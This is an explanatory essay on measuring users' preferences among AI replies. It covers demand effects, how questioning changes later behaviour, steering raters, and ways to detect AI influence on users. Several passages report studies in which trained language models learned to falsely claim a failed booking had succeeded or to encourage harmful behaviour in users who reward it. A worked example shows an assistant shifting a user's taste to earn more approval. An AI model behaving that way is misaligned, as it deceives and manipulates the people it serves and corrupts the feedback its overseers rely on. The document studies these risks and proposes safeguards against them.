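A staircase procedure needs a quantity that can be raised or lowered, such as a sum of money or the volume of a sound. Generated text has no equivalent, because an assistant can ask for a reply that is "a bit more accurate" but can't be sure how much better the result will be for the user.

Scores can partly fill this gap. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) models users' choices between chatbot replies from features such as length, hedging and judged accuracy out of 10. If the replies are otherwise alike, an average user has a 57% chance of picking a reply that scores 10 for accuracy over one that scores 7, but a 73% chance of picking a 7 over a 3. Each point therefore adds about 0.09 to the log-odds of being picked between 7 and 10, and about 0.25 between 3 and 7. A method that treats every point as equal would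 misjudge which pairs users find nearly equal. Changing the replies' accuracy scores would reveal nothing about the preferences of the 16% of users who put no weight on judged accuracy.

Alternatively, a system can learn where each text belongs from other people's answers. Gautheron and colleagues did not know at the start how hard their trivia questions were, so they estimated the difficulty as participants answered. Early participants had to answer nearly all the questions, and later ones fewer. This works when many people see the same texts, as hired raters can, but an assistant usually writes a new reply for each user.

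A system may have only a reward model's prediction of how good a new reply is. Suppose it tries to pair equally good replies, but its predictions are typically off by 2 units of noise. Each answer then gives about 40% less information than an answer about a perfectly balanced pair would, though still more than the random pairs in the earlier example gave. Systematic errors are more serious. If the reward model overrates long replies, many of the pairs it predicts to be close will contain a long, weak reply and a short, good one. Raters' choices can correct this error, but only if the raters don't overrate long replies too.

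## When the questioner changes the rater's answers

Experimenters try to have no stake in which option a person picks, and they assume that asking about a preference doesn't change it. Both conditions are doubtful when an AI assistant writes the options, chooses the questions, and is then trained on the answers. They don't hold perfectly in laboratories either, and researchers have measured how far they fail.

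### Guessing what the experimenter wants

A demand effect is a change in a person's behaviour caused by her guess about what the experimenter hopes to find. Random assignment doesn't remove it, because the treatment can affect the guess. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, imagine a man who would naturally give a stranger $4 out of $10, whether or not the stranger knows about the choice. If the stranger knows, the man infers that the experimenter wants generosity and gives $5, but if the stranger doesn't know, he infers the opposite and gives nothing. The experimenter reports a $5 effect, although the true effect is zero.

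Their remedy is to create demand effects deliberately in both directions. They told some participants that they expected people who read these instructions to give more than they normally would, and told others that they expected less. If people generally try to please the experimenter, and the hints are at least as informative as anything participants could guess for themselves, the average amount people would give without demand effects should lie between the two groups' averages.

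Across eleven standard tasks and about 19,000 participants, the two groups differed by an average of 0.13 standard deviations. When the researchers instead told one group "You will do us a favor" by doing more, and the other by doing less, the difference was 0.6 standard deviations. Demand effects in ordinary experiments are therefore probably small, though people respond strongly to an explicit request.

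A developer could use the same method with raters. Suppose raters pick T 66% of the time when the developer says it expects them to choose thorough answers more often, and 58% when it says it expects them to do so less often. Ignoring lapses and order, D/s is between 0.32 and 0.66. These bounds are less reliable when an assistant asks the questions in conversation. The assistant's wording may push users harder than the developer's hints do, for example by recommending T, and may push different users in different directions.

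### Questions that change later behaviour

Answering a question can also change what a person does afterwards. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 tests in which researchers asked people whether they intended or expected to do something. Asking raised the behavior by 0.24 standard deviations on average, roughly enough to increase the share of people who do it from 50% to 61%.

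Other reviews found smaller effects. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* found an effect of 0.06 for questionnaires, which would raise a rate of 50% to about 53%. *Does involvement in a cohort study improve health and affect health inequalities?* reports that an earlier review found 0.09, with signs that studies that found no effect had gone unpublished. Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016), in a commentary with the same title as Wood and colleagues' review, conclude that the case for using such questions in public health is limited. One questionnaire therefore probably has little effect, but an assistant can ask about the same taste every day.

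To measure this effect, a developer has to leave some users unasked and compare their later behaviour with that of users who were asked. *The mere-measurement effect of patient-reported outcomes* recommends observing the outcome without requiring a response, because asking about it would mean questioning the comparison group too. For example, the developer of an assistant could record how often users in each group expand a short answer to read more.

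### The rule against deception

Experimental economists have a rule against deceiving participants that psychologists often don't follow. Wu's study of swapped choices, for example, depended on deception. The economists' reason is largely practical: payments and instructions can't shape behaviour as intended if people don't believe them. De Quidt and colleagues add that their bounds would fail if participants were used to second-guessing experimenters and ignored the hints. They also worded the hints to be true, as the researchers did expect more giving from people who had just read that the researchers expected more.

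An assistant breaks this rule if it tells a user that her answer will determine how it writes for her, and then ignores the answer. It can also deceive her through the options themselves. Suppose option S includes the false claim that more yeast will always rescue a flat loaf. If she picks S, her choice shows what she would want if that were true. Swapping the order of the options or repeating the question would not reveal the problem.

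### Training raters to fit the model

Some researchers deliberately influence raters to answer in ways that fit the model used to interpret their answers. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with short paths in a delivery game. A vehicle loses one point for each move and gains one for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination.

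Suppose two paths each take three moves. The first collects two coins and ends ten moves from the destination, while the second collects nothing and ends four moves away. The first has the higher score so far (−1 against −3), but the second can lead to a higher final score (43 against 39). Most reward learning assumes that people prefer the path with the higher score so far, called its partial return. An alternative model assumes that they prefer the path with less regret, which is how far a path falls short of the best possible play.

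The researchers compared three ways of steering people towards one model or the other: displaying each path's partial return or regret, teaching people to calculate it, and rewording the question. The table shows the share of answers that matched each model, first for a control group and then for the group steered towards that model.

| Method | People per group | Match with partial return | Match with regret |
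|---|---|---|---|
| Display the quantity | 39–43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Teach it in one game, then test in another | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Reword the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

The control group in the rewording experiment answered "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers towards the partial return model, but "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no clear effect. In a version of the game with random teleports, a question designed to favour a third model moved answers significantly towards the regret model instead. Each group had nine or ten people, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

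Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that their methods change how people express a preference without changing the preference itself. This is plausible because they taught everyone the game's scoring rules and filtered out people who didn't understand them. But this design also limits what the experiment shows about people's own tastes. The group taught partial return had to say which path had "the highest score so far", a question with a correct answer regardless of what anyone prefers.

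When asked how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, people taught partial return gave an average of 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for people taught regret. This suggests that some people applied the rule without adopting it. Teaching partial return also raised the match between people's answers and that rule by 22 points, but the reward functions learned from those answers performed worse than those learned from the control group's.

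The claim that training changes only how raters express their preferences is harder to defend for chatbot answers, where raters have no existing scoring rules to rely on. A rater who learns to count useful facts may come to value long answers. A developer could test for this by teaching two groups different rules, then inferring each group's preferences from its answers using the rule it was taught. If training changed only expression, the inferred preferences should match. Some weeks later, the developer could ask both groups and an untrained group the original plain question, and let them choose an assistant for their own use. All three groups should choose alike if the training left their preferences unchanged.

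### Serving a preference or shifting it

Suppose an assistant earns a point each time a user approves of its answer. She approves with probability F(u), where u is the value she puts on the answer. She values short answers at +1 and long ones at −1. The assistant could write short answers, or it could write long ones and keep telling her that serious bakers want the full explanation. Suppose that after one conversation of the second kind, she values long answers at +2.

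| Strategy | Approval in the first conversation | Approval in each later one | Expected points in ten conversations | Value of each answer by her original preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve her preference | 73% | 73% | 7.3 | +1 |
| Shift her preference | 27% | 88% | 8.2 | −1 |

Shifting her preference earns more approval in total from the fifth conversation onwards. The assistant can learn to do this without planning to manipulate her, because training reinforces whatever raises approval. A developer who saw only the approval rates would conclude that the second strategy served her better.

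*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example. Bob initially rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100, but once he believes them he rates it at +100. A system that maximises the ratings he gives at the time will show him conspiracy theories whenever it has more than two steps in which to benefit. Judging everything by his initial preference prevents this only if he starts as a non-believer. If he already believes the theories, the system will keep him believing them.

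They compared eight possible objectives for such cases. Each either led to undesirable influence or was so cautious that doing nothing was often the only acceptable action. They also point out that the same numbers can describe welcome influence. The baker might come to like long answers because they have taught her how dough works, and her approval alone isn't enough to distinguish this from flattery.

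*Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) suggests considering how people want their preferences to form. The baker might accept changing her mind because of a better loaf but object to being told what serious bakers want. A developer would need to ask her early, before the assistant could influence this preference too.

Training experiments show that a language model can learn to win approval by deceiving or manipulating users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a small model trained on ratings from simulated users. When a travel booking failed and the user couldn't see the error, the model learned to claim success or to talk the user out of the trip. In simulated therapy, it learned to encourage harmful behaviour only in users who would reward it for doing so, even when they were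 just 2% of users.

Adding safety data to the training reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out problematic conversations worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The conversations had only one or two turns, so these experiments are better evidence that models exploit flawed feedback than that they change people's preferences over time.

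### How far AI conversations move people

Talking with an AI system can change people's political opinions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in Britain discussed a policy with an AI system or a human persuader. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the AI systems raised agreement by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, and elite debaters raised it by 8. Limiting the AI systems to human speed and message length removed their advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching.

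Covert influence in ordinary use had a much smaller effect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday tasks. For one group, the chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, that group's views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after one openly persuasive conversation. Two fifths of the group never saw the subject mentioned, but even if the whole effect came from the rest, their views moved by only about 0.06 standard deviations.

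This is reassuring about politics but less so about preferences for AI answers. Universal basic income rarely comes up in conversation, but every reply has a length and a tone, so an assistant can influence what its user likes about replies each time it answers. No one has shown that such preferences move as easily as opinions on policy, but the assistant would not face the lack of openings that limited Velez and colleagues' chatbot.

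An AI system may influence people even when it isn't instructed to persuade them. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, had 616 people talk aloud with an AI system about feminism. Their opinions became more favourable even when the system took no side. Everyone discussed the topic, so thinking about it or answering the same questions twice may have contributed to the change. The system's flattery and accommodation affected how people experienced the conversation but were not associated with opinion change.

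People's ratings of an AI system may not reveal its influence either. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an assistant that adapted its arguments to each participant's situation changed more of their rankings than one that did not, but participants rated the two about the same. An AI system may also affect what people say differently from what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour across 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type. A developer should therefore check whether users who say they have come to like long answers actually read them.

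A preference model's predictions can influence the choices they are tested against, so accuracy alone does not validate the model. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) describes a game in which an AI system predicted whether people would take one box or two. When it predicted two boxes in every round, its accuracy rose over five rounds because people changed their behaviour. Similarly, an assistant that predicts that a user prefers long answers, and then writes only long ones, may create that preference.

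### Raters who answer to teach the system

People can also change their answers to influence an AI system when they know they are training it. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. People who believed they were training an AI proposer rejected more offers of $1 to $3 than a control group did, but the two groups treated offers of $4 to $6 the same. A second experiment found the same shift in people who would never encounter the AI system they were training.

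Participants received 5% of their winnings from one of 24 rounds, so rejecting a $3 offer cost them only 0.6 cents on average. Larger stakes might reduce the effect. But a rater who compares chatbot answers usually gives up nothing by choosing what she wants the system to learn, so small stakes are realistic.

In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), the change in participants' behaviour persisted in a later session, even though the researchers told them that their choices would no longer train anything. The researchers interpret this as a habit. Asking people to answer as they normally would may therefore not restore their earlier behaviour. Each of the five experiments had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an account from the researchers' university, WashU.

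Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) designed a version of the task in which accepting unfair offers would have earned trainers more money both immediately and later (*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*). Trainers still rejected the offers, so they were not simply trying to earn more. The researchers attribute the rejections to intuition more than calculation.

Other raters may misreport their preferences to change the result. Suppose a company sets the length of its answers by averaging the lengths three people ask for, on a scale from 0 to 10. One woman wants 5, and the others ask for 8 and 9. If she reports 5, the average is 7.3, but if she reports 0, it falls to 5.7, which is closer to what she wants. Using the median removes this incentive, because the result is 8 whether she reports 5 or 0. A forced choice between two answers also limits how far she can exaggerate on that pair,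 but she can still pick the shorter answer every time, even when the longer one is better.

Hiding the purpose of the ratings would break the rule against deception. A developer can instead separate two questions that raters may otherwise mix up: "Which answer would you rather receive?" and "Which answer should the assistant give other people?" A rater may sincerely choose S for herself and T for beginners. Neither choice is a mistake, but only the first shows which answer she prefers for her own use.

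### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | What it prevents or detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A separate system asks the questions, and developers do not train the assistant on the answers | Questions that favour the assistant | Influence from earlier conversations |
| Developers fix the questions in advance | Changes in wording or selection that favour one answer | Persuasion between questions |
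| Developers measure again after a delay | Effects that fade after a conversation | Lasting influence, welcome or not |
| Some users have an assistant that developers do not train on approval | The assistant's average influence | Opposite shifts that cancel, and harm to a small group |

Using fixed questions is less efficient than choosing each question based on earlier answers. A compromise is to let the assistant choose its own questions in conversation and to check the results with a fixed set that it never sees.

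Velez and colleagues combined several of these safeguards. They asked everyone the same questions in separate surveys and gave a comparison group the unmodified chatbot. In a side experiment, they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that either praised it or gave a balanced view, then measured their opinions straight afterward and again three weeks later. Praise moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations at first, and 0.101 remained after three weeks, so the first measurement alone would have overstated the lasting effect.

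A developer could use a similar design to study users' preferences about answer length. Suppose the share who prefer long answers rises from 40% to 52% among users of an assistant trained on approval, and from 40% to 46% among users of an untrained one. The training accounts for 6 points of the first group's rise, and the other 6 come from something both groups shared, such as using an assistant or answering the survey. Both groups then use the untrained assistant for three weeks. If the shares are then 48% and 46%, the gap has shrunk from 6 points to 2, so a third of the training's influence has lasted.

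Comparing group averages is a poor way to detect the kind of manipulation that Williams and colleagues found. If an assistant shifts the choices of 2% of users by 50 percentage points, the overall average moves by one point. With one answer per user, a developer would need about 39,000 users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that change. It would be more efficient to separately test users who show signs of depending on the assistant.

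None of these comparisons shows whether a change was good for the user. *DeliberationBench* (2026) offers one standard for public questions by comparing opinion changes after AI conversations with those in deliberative polls, where people receive balanced information and discuss the issue with one another. No such poll exists for a baker's taste in explanations, but the separate system could ask her at the start which kinds of influence she would accept, and later show her what changed and how the assistant argued for the change. If she objects, the developer should not count her approval after the change as evidence of what she prefers.
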